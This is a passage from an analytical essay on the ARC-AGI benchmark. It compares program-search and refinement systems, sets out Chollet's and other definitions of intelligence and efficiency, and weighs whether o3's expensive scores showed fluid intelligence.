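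If *p* is close to zero, writing programs achieves very little. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis reports that three months of work on a program-writing system for ARC-AGI-2 ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set, equivalent to solving two of its 120 tasks.

### Refinement with feedback

Berman's system of December 2024 relied more heavily on refinement than Greenblatt's. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote up to 500 Python functions per task over several rounds. The software ranked the functions by how many examples they solved completely, then by how many cells they got right. It showed the best ones to the model, which wrote the next round. The system scored 53.6% on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, a record that o3-preview broke two weeks later.

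Always keeping the top functions can lead the search into a dead end. Suppose 30 functions solve the first two examples, and one other function solves only the third. A system that keeps the best ten will discard that function, even though it contains an idea the others lack. Berman therefore added prompts that combined several functions, including, for each example, at least one that had solved it.

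Berman also compared refinement with plain sampling at an equal number of model calls. On 60 training tasks, generating 200 functions in one round solved 42 tasks, and generating 50 in each of four rounds solved 45. This is weak evidence for refinement, because even if the four-round version solved the same 42 tasks and three more, a difference that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

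In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), Berman replaced the Python functions with instructions in English because many ARC-AGI-2 rules were awkward to write as code. xAI's model Grok-4 wrote 30 sets of instructions for a task. Other copies of the model followed each set on the example inputs, and the software scored the results. If no set was perfect, the system revised the best five separately and then combined the best five to make five more, for at most 40 in total.

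The new version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Its check is less exact than running code, since a model can misapply good instructions or inadvertently correct bad ones, but it can test rules that are hard to program.

The company Poetiq built a refinement system around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize verified that it raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. The two results do not show how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from calling the model more often. The news site The Decoder reported that Poetiq later reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

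In February 2026, the AI company Imbue (2026) used a similar method, which evolves code through repeated revision, on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The method multiplied the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 by 2.8 and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 1.8. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reached 95%. Trelis also had models write Python for ARC-AGI-2, so the programming language cannot explain its much lower score. Much of the difference probably comes from the strength of the underlying model.

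Refinement works best when an early attempt has the right idea and a small error. Berman found that many failed functions produced grids with only one or two wrong cells. But a program can get most cells right without capturing any of the rule. If a rule changes two cells in a 10 by 10 grid, a program that returns its input unchanged gets 98% of the cells right. Greenblatt had to reject such answers explicitly, and *ConceptSearch* (2024), a study of program search with language models, warns that very different programs can produce similar grids.

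When the model's first idea is wrong, feedback may only lead it to patch that idea. Land found that repeated refinement made the candidates more alike and lowered the score. In Moghe and Chin's system, removing feedback from failed examples lowered the score by only 0.75 points. Letting the system go back and look for a new pattern when its current rule failed raised the score by 9.75 points, from 57.5% to 67.25%, and raised the cost from $0.25 to $0.62 per task.

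### Search without a neural network

All the refinement systems above depend on large language models. Nicky Case and Nora Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how well search performs without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to 16 of 120 tasks. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035.

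AlexNot evolves small programs and selects those that describe the examples most compactly, with as few errors as possible. For the mirror puzzle, "mirror, then turn red to blue" is short and makes no errors. A program that listed the colour of every cell in the three outputs would also make no errors, but it would be much longer and useless for the test input. Hand-written detectors, instead of training, guide the search by suggesting which changes to try. They detect patterns that people recognise early in life.

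AlexNot's result is better than past results from enumeration would suggest, because ARC-AGI-2's designers had removed tasks that brute-force programs could solve. Case and Danger compare it with the third-best entry in the 2025 Kaggle competition, which scored 12.64%. That entry was tested on private tasks, whereas AlexNot's developers could see the public ones. AlexNot's score also has a standard error of about 3 points on 120 tasks, so the two scores are too close to rank.

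AlexNot was fast enough to run alongside NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private set. Together they scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The live leaderboard uses the semi-private set, according to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The combination plausibly helped too, because Bober-Irizar and Banerjee had already found on ARC-AGI-1 that language models and hand-written search programs solved different groups of tasks and scored higher together than either did alone.

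## Efficiency in definitions of intelligence

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in gaining new skills. His formula measures how efficiently a system uses information, and it has no term for computation, time or money. A system that writes 1,024 answers to a puzzle that takes people about half a minute could therefore still score well, even though it seems inefficient.

### Chollet's formula

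The formula uses algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A 30 by 30 grid of red cells has low complexity, because a short instruction can fill all 900 cells. A grid of random colours has high complexity, because any program that draws it has to list almost every cell. Chollet writes *H*(*s*) for the complexity of *s*, and *H*(*s*|*t*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when *t* is already available.

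Chollet also distinguishes a learning system from the programs it produces. An engine that studies an ARC puzzle and writes a program to solve it is an "intelligent system" in his terms. The finished program has skill at that puzzle but no intelligence, and he compares it to the ink and paper of a written proof.

For a chosen set of tasks, the system's intelligence is the average over those tasks of

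*ω* × *θ* × Σ [Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)].

| Symbol | Meaning | In an ARC puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | The level of skill that counts as solving the task | Every output cell correct |
| *ω* | The value we place on reaching that level | The same for every puzzle |
| *C* | A curriculum, or one possible course of training on the task | The example pairs |
| Pr(*C*) | The probability of that curriculum | 1, since the examples are fixed |
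| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty | How much of the rule the examples leave open |
| *P* | Priors | Relevant knowledge the system starts with |
| *E* | Experience | Relevant new information in the examples |

Generalisation difficulty compares two programs. One is the shortest program that handles new inputs well enough, called the solution here. The other is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. *GD* is the part of the solution that is still missing when we have the training program and the system's initial state:

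*GD* = *H*(solution | training program, initial system) / *H*(solution).

Generalization difficulty (*GD*) runs from 0 to 1. If the shortest program for the examples also works on new inputs, *GD* is 0 and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence. Chollet describes *GD* in words as the fraction of the solution's complexity that that program explains, but his equation gives the fraction it leaves unexplained.

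Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it sees the task:

*P* = [*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | initial system)] / *H*(solution).

Only knowledge relevant to the task counts toward *P*. For a grid puzzle, a language model's knowledge of French history adds almost nothing, but training on similar puzzles may add a lot.

Experience is the relevant information in the data that is new to the system at each training step, summed over all steps and divided by *H*(solution). A fast learner that has absorbed an example gains no experience from seeing it again, while a slow learner that needs ten repetitions gains some from each one.

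The sum covers only the curricula that lead to success, so a system that learns a task half the time gets about half the credit. Averaging over tasks prevents a system from earning a high rating through one narrow skill. Chollet leaves open the choice of tasks and their values, but recommends tasks that matter to people if the aim is to measure human-like intelligence.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a piece of data. Chollet listed the lack of a measure of generalisation difficulty as a weakness of ARC. The benchmark approximates the definition by limiting the knowledge and examples a solver needs, which should keep *P* and *E* small.

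### Two systems with equal skill

Suppose systems A and B face the same task, whose solution is 100 bits long. Each starts with 20 of those bits, so *P* is 0.2. The examples contain another 30 bits. Each system has to supply the last 50 by generalising, so *GD* is 0.5. Both always end with the same correct program, and *ω* and *θ* are 1.

A absorbs the examples at once, so its experience is 0.3. B goes through them three times and absorbs nothing until the third, so the same 30 bits are new to it each time and its experience is 0.9.

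| System | Skill reached | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solves the task | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | Solves the task | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

A rates more than twice as high as B, although their skill is equal.

Now suppose A tested ten candidate programs on the examples before choosing one, and a third system tested a million. If the third system also read the examples once and started with the same knowledge as A, its rating is also 1.00. It did 100,000 times as much work as A but got no extra information from the task.

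o3-preview differed from B because the task supplied its examples only once. Each of the 1,024 samples read the puzzle afresh, but that rereading took place inside the system. Both of o3-preview's budgets therefore involved the same priors and the same experience. If we apply the formula literally, the more expensive configuration was more intelligent, provided that some of the extra tasks it solved required generalisation.

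### What the formula leaves out

Directly after the formula, Chollet acknowledges that it covers only information efficiency. He lists several alternatives that a researcher could measure: the computation a finished program uses, the computation needed to produce it, the time and energy this takes, or the risk the learner runs while gathering experience. He suggests that any of these could be added to the formula as a regularisation term, or penalty.

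He left them out because he considered information efficiency the most useful guide for research in 2019, though he expected the others to matter in specialised applications. He also noted that information efficiency is often a proxy for energy and risk efficiency. For example, an animal that learns to avoid a predator after one encounter spends less energy and faces less danger than one that needs five.

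In Chollet's framework, the computation o3-preview uses to generate its samples counts as computation used to produce a solution, which he calls training-time computation. The term can mislead modern readers because his definition of training includes studying the examples of a single puzzle, which AI companies now count as test time.

Later descriptions of Chollet's definition mostly treat efficiency as the efficient use of information. ARC Prize's summary names only prior knowledge and experience as resources. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about artificial general intelligence, also reads Chollet's comparison with people as one of data efficiency. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists time and computation among the resources an intelligent system should save, but it combines them all into a count of moves, which excludes internal reasoning.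 *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions based on learning efficiency assume unlimited resources and computing time.

Cost per task therefore differs from efficiency in Chollet's definition, and one can improve while the other worsens. Training a model on millions of ARC-like puzzles may make it very cheap to run on the benchmark, but it raises *P* and so lowers the model's rating. A system with little built-in knowledge that searches for hours may cost far more to run but rate higher.

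This does not show that computation is irrelevant to intelligence. Chollet presented his definition as a useful guide for research rather than the only correct one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue by the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich, one speaker accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday concept of intelligence is nothing more than that.

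### Definitions with and without a resource limit

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence by performance alone. Their agent interacts with an environment, such as a game, and receives rewards that add up to at most 1. Its intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, weighted by simplicity:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*).

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, *V* is the expected total reward and *K* is another symbol for algorithmic complexity. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it earns high rewards in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere.

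Under this definition, using more computation does not lower an agent's rating. The highest-rated agent, which Hutter named AIXI, cannot run on a computer because it would have to calculate quantities that no program can. Learning speed does affect the rating, since an agent that learns quickly from past data usually earns more reward.

Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that a limit is superfluous if every possible machine has limited resources. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, the limit would be wrong, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. We would not consider the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

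The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by resources. It is less helpful for judging an expensive ARC score, because there the doubt is whether the system has the ability at all or has used computation in its place.

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system must work with a roughly constant processing capacity and accept new tasks of any kind at any moment. Solutions lose value over time, so a correct answer can be worthless if it arrives too late.

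Wang holds that a system is only computing if it has a complete procedure for a problem and enough time to run it. In his view, a puzzle doesn't require intelligence from a machine that can try every possible rule, although it may still require it from a person. Legg and Hutter quote an earlier version of Wang's definition alongside three others that mention limits. They tentatively class the other three as superfluous, which suggests they consider Wang's wrong.

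Wang's approach is hard to turn into a score because he counts the attempt to adapt as intelligent even when it fails. Crosby and Shevlin reply in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that success at tasks should count slightly more, as it does when we judge animals and human experts.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin supplied a way to put running time and program length on one scale. His measure, from 1973, is

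*Kt*(*x*) = the smallest value of [length of *p* + log(running time of *p*)],

where *p* is any program that produces *x*. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time costs the same as making the program one bit longer. A 50-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a value of 60. A 45-bit program that takes about a billion steps has a value of 75, so the longer but faster program wins.

The measure is closely related to blind search. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) describes Levin search, which tries programs in an order based on *Kt* and gives shorter programs more running time. It needs roughly 2 to the power of *Kt* steps in total. On this scale, the 171-fold increase in o3-preview's samples amounts to 7.4 bits.

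José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Levin's measure in the C-test, a set of letter sequences for people and machines to complete. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. According to *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), people in early experiments did worse on more complex sequences, and their results correlated with their IQ scores.

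The running time in *Kt* is that of the program that produces the answer. It measures the difficulty of the question, so a test-taker who spends a week on a sequence loses no marks. Legg and Hutter similarly suggest using *Kt* in a practical version of their own test to measure the environments, not to penalize the agent for the time it takes.

### Can enumeration pass any test?

The main argument for limiting resources in a test like ARC is that a machine with unlimited resources could pass any test of this kind by trying every possible rule, which would show no intelligence. A high score without a limit on computation is therefore weak evidence of intelligence.

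In a related argument, Pfister and Jud say that an ARC solver can try as many rules as its computer allows, because every rule combines operations from a small, finite set and the solver can check candidates on the examples. They argue that this approach does not work for most problems outside such puzzles, because people have no ready-made list of operations and cannot test a solution in advance.

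However, a rule can fit the examples and still be wrong, as with the green cells in the mirror puzzle, and there are always many such rules. If the missing output is a 3 by 3 grid, there are a billion possible answers. For each of them, some program reproduces all the examples and then draws that grid for the test input, if only by storing the examples and the grid. Checking programs on the examples therefore cannot eliminate any of these answers. Pfister and Jud say that a rule is correct exactly when it fits every example pair. This is too strong, although they add elsewhere that the solver needs the simplest such rule.

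Number sequences have the same problem. Legg and Hutter note that 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 10, following the rule 2*k*, or with 58, following 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48. The next number can be anything, because adding *c*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3)(*k* − 4) to 2*k* leaves the first four numbers unchanged and makes the fifth 10 + 24*c*, for any value of *c*.

An enumerating machine therefore needs a way to choose among the rules that fit. The usual choice is the simplest rule, following Occam's razor. A machine that tries programs from shortest to longest does this automatically. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains that the C-test admits a sequence only if no program of similar length produces a different continuation. ARC's designers make no such calculation and rely on people agreeing about the answer.

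*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor in their definition of intelligence. Chollet gives an example in which the simpler rule fails. Two points on a line are labelled, −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true. The short rule "true if greater than zero" fits both but mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the known points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

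Chollet's formula gives an intelligence of 0 to a machine that always returns the shortest program that fits the examples, because the machine can succeed only on tasks where *GD* is 0. These tasks require no generalisation, so a person who saw the same short rule at a glance would get no credit for them either. The formula therefore excludes this kind of brute force regardless of how much searching it involves. Chollet doubted that choosing the simplest program would work well on ARC, but Case and Danger's AlexNot had some success with a preference for compact programs.

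Simplicity also depends on the programming language. If the language has an operation that mirrors a grid, mirroring is a short program. Otherwise, the program for mirroring may be longer than the program for a rule that nobody would consider. The claim about enumeration is therefore true only if someone has given the machine a ranking of rules by simplicity that is close to the puzzle author's, because extra computation cannot correct a bad ranking. Providing a good ranking seems feasible for ARC, since the puzzles rely on a short list of basic concepts that a programmer can write down.

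### Block's machine and its critics

The claim that enumeration shows no intelligence resembles an argument by the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block discusses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines that programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit within the test's time limit. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line.

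The machine would pass, but Block argues that it has no intelligence of its own because its programmers worked out all its replies. If he is right, two systems could behave identically although only one of them is intelligent. Judging whether a system is intelligent would then require knowing how it produced its answers, not just its test score.

Legg and Hutter accept a machine as intelligent if it performs well across a wide range of environments, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. This is consistent with their definition, but it effectively rejects the distinction that Block's example is meant to reveal.

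The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's explanation. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If he is right, the example does not show that we need to look inside a system to judge whether it is intelligent.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber's reply is the most useful for ARC. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he calls memorised answers the best argument against tests based on behaviour, and cites his own paper, which argues that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test. The table of answers it would need grows so quickly with the length of the conversation that the physical universe could not hold one for a long enough test. A table of ARC answers would have the same problem, because there are 10^900 possible grids of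 30 by 30 cells. Passing a test can be good evidence of intelligence if the alternative explanation requires impossible resources.

Block's example only partly supports the claim about enumeration. His machine retrieves answers that people worked out beforehand, while an enumerating machine finds a rule it was not given, for a puzzle it may never have seen. That is a crude but real way to solve new problems, and people also try out ideas and discard them. A safer claim is that success through blind search shows much less intelligence than the same success by a person.

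### A ceiling or a charge for every dollar

Even this weaker claim supports the conclusion that accuracy without a limit is weak evidence of an ability. A score is good evidence of an ability if systems with the ability are much more likely to reach that score than systems without it. If blind search could also reach the score, it does little to distinguish the two kinds of system.

A limit on computation can restore the difference between blind and guided search. A library of 100 grid operations allows a trillion six-step programs. If a system may test only a million of them per puzzle, blind search will find a particular one about once in a million puzzles. A system that regularly solves such puzzles within the limit must have good guidance about where to look, whether from reasoning, training or its programmers.

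The same argument gives little support to a penalty proportional to cost. Suppose one system finds the six-step program after 1,000 attempts and another after 100,000. Either is unlikely to have found it by blind search. A proportional penalty would make the second look 100 times worse, although the first narrowed the search by a factor of a billion and the second by a factor of ten million. On a logarithmic scale like Levin's, these factors correspond to about 30 and 23 bits of guidance. If a benchmark is to reward efficiency below the ceiling, a penalty for each doubling of computation fits the argument better than a penalty for each dollar.

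Choosing a ceiling is harder for language models than for this example. A sample from o3-preview contained tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, in which the model may have considered and rejected several rules, so we cannot count it as one blind guess. No one knows how many samples an unintelligent system would need for the same score. A limit in dollars is even less direct, because it allows more search whenever computing becomes cheaper.

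Psychologists face a similar choice when they test people. A speed test has easy questions and a tight time limit, so the score depends mainly on how many a person finishes. A power test has harder questions and enough time for most people to attempt them all. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern test with a format like ARC's, can be given with or without a time limit. A tight limit may change what the test measures, because the main modern classification of mental abilities separates processing speed from fluid reasoning. Most time limits only cap the time allowed, although some tests award extra points for quick answers. Time is a better guide to effort in people than in computers, which can work on many samples at once.

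Lowering a system's score for every dollar it spends needs a different justification, such as the view that using few resources is itself part of intelligence. Wang's definition comes closest to this view, because under it an answer loses value as time passes. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence but consider intelligence per unit of computation an important goal for AI research. That is a reason to report a system's cost beside its score without combining the two, which avoids the dispute over definitions.

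## Whether o3's expensive score showed fluid intelligence

The dispute over o3-preview is about three separate questions, namely whether the model found rules it had not seen before, whether it found them the way people do, and whether it found them cheaply. Chollet argued that it did find new rules but conceded that its method was expensive. Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud, of the research institute Lab42, replied that finding such rules takes little intelligence if a machine can try enough of them. Mitchell mainly doubted that o3 used the same kind of abstraction as people.

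### The main positions

In ARC Prize's report on the test, Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and was arguably approaching human performance on ARC. He denied that the scores came only from brute force, but he also denied that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy tasks.

In Chollet's account, a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human text, and a prompt retrieves one for the model to apply. This can produce any amount of skill at familiar tasks, but it fails when no stored program fits. He argued that to solve a new puzzle, a system has to combine pieces of what it knows into a new program while it works, and that o3 could do this but GPT-4o could not. In January 2025, he added that passing ARC-AGI-1 meant a system had more than zero fluid intelligence,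 but was weak evidence of how much it had.

Chollet speculated that this ability came from a search through chains of thought, with a second model as judge. He compared it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. He thought the judging model might approve a bad solution to an unfamiliar puzzle, because a computer cannot test instructions in English the way it tests code.

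Pfister and Jud accept that o3 searches in this way but reach the opposite conclusion. They define intelligence as the ability to create new skills for unknown conditions, and attribute o3's score to knowledge and computing resources that let it search a given space of solutions effectively.

Pfister and Jud distinguish between exploration, finding a useful way to frame a problem, and exploitation, finding the best solution within that frame. A traveller might first decide to treat a journey as a trade-off between time and money, and then compare routes. ARC fixes the frame in advance, because the solver always looks for the simplest rule that turns the inputs into the outputs. Pfister and Jud consider framing the harder part of most problems. They propose testing systems in simulated worlds that the systems know nothing about beforehand. In one, the system would control a robot on Mars and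 build a shelter for astronauts. Another would be a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe.

They are right that a high ARC score is no evidence that a system can decide what kind of problem it faces, whether or not o3 searches. This doesn't show that o3 lacked intelligence on the puzzles themselves, and their argument for that conclusion is weaker. They quote Chollet's explanation of the token count without his warning that it was speculation. They also describe o3 as trying combinations of predefined operations, but nobody has shown that OpenAI gave it a list of such operations.

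Much of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Chollet regards a search that recombines knowledge to fit a new puzzle as the ability ARC was meant to detect, while Pfister and Jud regard it as an alternative to that ability.

Mitchell's response, *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, begins by explaining that ARC had attracted her because a solver should need little or no training on the puzzles, only a few examples of each rule, and ideally little computation. She had written on Bluesky that solving the tasks by brute force defeated their purpose. In her longer response she withdrew the term "brute force", because o3 generates each chain of thought in an intelligent way. She preferred "heuristic search", which uses good but fallible guidance. Her example was Deep Blue, which looked ahead through possible chess moves and judged the resulting positions with a formula written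 by people.

Mitchell was more interested in whether o3 had found abstractions that it could use elsewhere. Researchers had trained a neural network to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. When others moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played far worse. It had apparently learned which actions suited particular patterns of pixels, without any general concept of a paddle or a ball. She proposed testing o3 on variants of the puzzles it had solved, and on the same concepts outside ARC.

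In *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that o3 was not comparable with people because it had trained on what he believed were hundreds of public ARC examples, while people need no such preparation.

### What OpenAI staff said about search

Some OpenAI staff denied that o3 used a separate search mechanism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said that o3 and its predecessors were still "just" large language models. He attributed o3's lead over o1 to more reinforcement learning.

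Lambert had reached a similar view of o1 a few weeks earlier. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued that any searching took place during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that the trained model wrote a single chain of thought from start to finish. He had previously believed that o1 searched when answering. In a later Interconnects discussion, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had signalled approval when he changed his mind. This evidence is second-hand, but it agrees with McAleese's statement.

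The two accounts overlap, because one chain of thought can include a kind of search. In a description of o1 that Lambert quotes, OpenAI says the model learns to correct its mistakes and change its approach when one fails. Chollet's account adds a second model that compares unfinished chains. McAleese's statement is evidence against such a model, but it does not settle how OpenAI chose an answer from 1,024 finished samples.

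Knowing which account is correct would not settle whether o3 showed fluid intelligence, because under either one the model could have considered many rules, and its first ideas could have been good or bad.

### Evidence that o3 found new rules

The smaller run is the best evidence against brute force, because o3 scored 75.7% with only six samples per task. Each sample contained about 56,000 tokens, so o3 could still have tried many rules. But if stating and checking a rule took 100 tokens, which is probably too few, six samples would cover only about 3,400 rules. A library of 100 grid operations has 10,000 two-step programs, so o3 must have had good guidance about which rules to try.

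A commenter in the LessWrong thread *o3* took the length of the samples as a sign that o3 was still listing and checking hypotheses to a significant extent. If so, o3 must have chosen its hypotheses well, because it listed so few. We can't tell from the sample count whether that ability came from general reasoning or from practice on ARC puzzles.

The tasks that o3 solved only with 1,024 samples are weaker evidence of fluid intelligence, because a single sample may rarely have been correct on them. Chollet's case does not depend on these tasks, since he described even the 75.7% score as a surprising and important increase.

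Chollet also argued that no amount of extra computation could have brought GPT-4 to o3's scores. Greenblatt's sampling partly contradicts this, since it used extra computation to raise the score of GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, from about 5% to 43%.

However, reaching o3's score this way would have been impractical. At Greenblatt's rate of about 3 points per doubling, going from 43% to 75.7% would take about 11 doublings, from 2,048 programs per task to roughly 4 million. The true number is probably higher, because such curves flatten near the top. In its earlier analysis of o1, ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark by this method would take more than 100 million programs. Greenblatt's software also ran each program on the examples, a check that o3 had to carry out in its own reasoning. Chollet was right about what was feasible but understated how much sampling could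 raise scores.

A system can score near 80% on ARC-AGI-1 without a general ability to solve new problems, though o3 may have used one. ARC Prize acknowledged in the same analysis that brute force with no AI could solve at least half of the benchmark. Chollet also reported in December 2024 that a large combination of low-compute competition entries, built specifically for ARC, had scored 81% on the private set.

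### The released o3 and o4-mini

Evidence from a model without direct ARC training came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. ARC Prize tested both at different levels of reasoning effort. The table shows their scores on the semi-private sets.

| Model and effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| o3, medium | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |
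| o4-mini, low | 21% | 1.6% | $0.05 |
| o4-mini, medium | 41% or 42% | 2.3% | $0.23 |

ARC Prize gives both figures for o4-mini at medium effort. The 53% for o3 may be slightly low, because the model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

This result supports Chollet's claim about new rules better than the 87.5% does. According to OpenAI, the model had no direct ARC training and used less computation than o3-preview, yet it solved about half of the tasks. ARC Prize found that most systems writing a single chain of thought reached no more than about 30%. However, it thought the model had likely had some indirect exposure, because the benchmark's public tasks are freely available.

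At high effort, o3 and o4-mini often timed out or failed to respond. Of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, o3 answered only 37 and o4-mini answered 29. ARC Prize kept these runs off its leaderboard and warned against reporting their accuracy. The tasks the models did answer were mostly the easier ones, so accuracy on them would have overstated the models' ability.

Longer reasoning seems to have helped. o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose 12 points from low to medium effort, and o4-mini's rose about 20. When OpenAI released o3, it also said that performance kept improving if the model could think for longer. On ARC-AGI-2, moving from low to medium effort about doubled o3's cost. If the cost rose by a similar factor on ARC-AGI-1, doubling it added as many points as o3-preview gained from 171 times as many samples. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the released model started from a lower score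 and had more room to improve. But the difference is large enough to suggest that extending a model's reasoning can raise its score much more cheaply than taking more samples.

Within a given run, however, ARC Prize found that o3's early responses were more accurate than its later ones, and that its incorrect answers tended to use more tokens. The extra reasoning did not necessarily cause the mistakes, since the model is likely both to take longer on harder puzzles and to get them wrong more often.

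We need to compare the same puzzle at different effort levels to separate the effect of reasoning from that of difficulty. ARC Prize compared puzzles that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, and found that high effort used more tokens to reach the same answers. This shows that high effort wastes tokens on easy puzzles, but not whether it helps on hard ones, because the comparison leaves out every puzzle that only one setting solved.

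### Forecasts and scores on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 was the next test of o3's ability to handle new rules. Several low figures for o3's score circulated in 2024 and 2025, but only those for the released model came from complete measurements.

| Date | Model | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, larger budget | Possibly under 30% | Chollet's forecast from early data |
| March 2025 | "o3-low", before o3's release | 4% | Estimate |
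| April 2025 | Released o3, low effort | 1.9% | Measured |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 2.9% | Measured |

The March estimate appears in Data Phoenix's report on the benchmark's launch. OpenAI had not yet released o3, so the estimate must refer to o3-preview at the smaller budget. The differences between 1.9%, 2.9% and 4% amount to two or three tasks out of 120, so they do not show that one version was better. Other companies' models did no better at the time. ARC Prize later compared reasoning systems from every major developer and described "common and complete failure on ARC-AGI-2".

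A fall from 53% to 2.9% is a serious problem for any claim that o3 had a broad ability to work out new rules. One explanation is that o3's higher score depended on simple tasks that brute force can solve, which the designers of ARC-AGI-2 tried to exclude. Another is that the new tasks combine several rules, so a solver has more chances to fail. If a model handled each rule correctly 53% of the time, it would get three in a row right only 15% of the time and five in a row only 4%. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

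In either case, o3 had a real but narrow ability to find new rules, which fits Chollet's view that it had some fluid intelligence but perhaps not much. Systems built on later language models have passed 70% on ARC-AGI-2, so o3's result is not evidence of a permanent limit on language models.

### Whether it found rules the way people do

o3-preview scored higher than most people. Beger and colleagues cite an average human score of 64% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 91.5% for o3-preview at its larger budget. But ARC Prize published examples of the roughly 9% of tasks that o3-preview missed and described them as straightforward for humans.

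In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar (writing as anokas) counted 34 unsolved tasks out of 400 and found that failures became more common as the grids grew. Models before o3 struggled once the example grids contained more than about 512 cells in total, while o3's limit was closer to 4,096. Grid size had little effect on people's success. o3 did better than the average person on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

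The text format probably explains some of o3's failures. A model reads a grid row by row, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. In several of the failed tasks, o3's answer seemed to follow the right rule but skipped a row or had the wrong grid size.

Bober-Irizar tested how puzzle size affected o1-mini, a smaller model, by duplicating every row and column of 39 puzzles it had solved. The rules stayed essentially the same, but the model solved only eight of the enlarged puzzles. Most ARC tasks have around 1,000 cells in their examples, so a model that learns to read grids of that size can suddenly solve many more of them. o3's lead over earlier models may therefore have come partly from reading large grids better, in which case ARC had understated how well the older models could reason.

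Beger, Mitchell and colleagues tested more directly the question Mitchell had raised in 2024. They used ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked the released o3 to state its rule as well as produce its grid, and compared its rules with those people had given in an earlier study. o3 solved 75.6% of the 480 puzzles when it could use Python, and people solved 73%.

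o3 and people differed more in their rules than in their scores. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples in a way the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples. The rule from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was to sort the objects by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples only because of the arbitrary numbers assigned to the colours.

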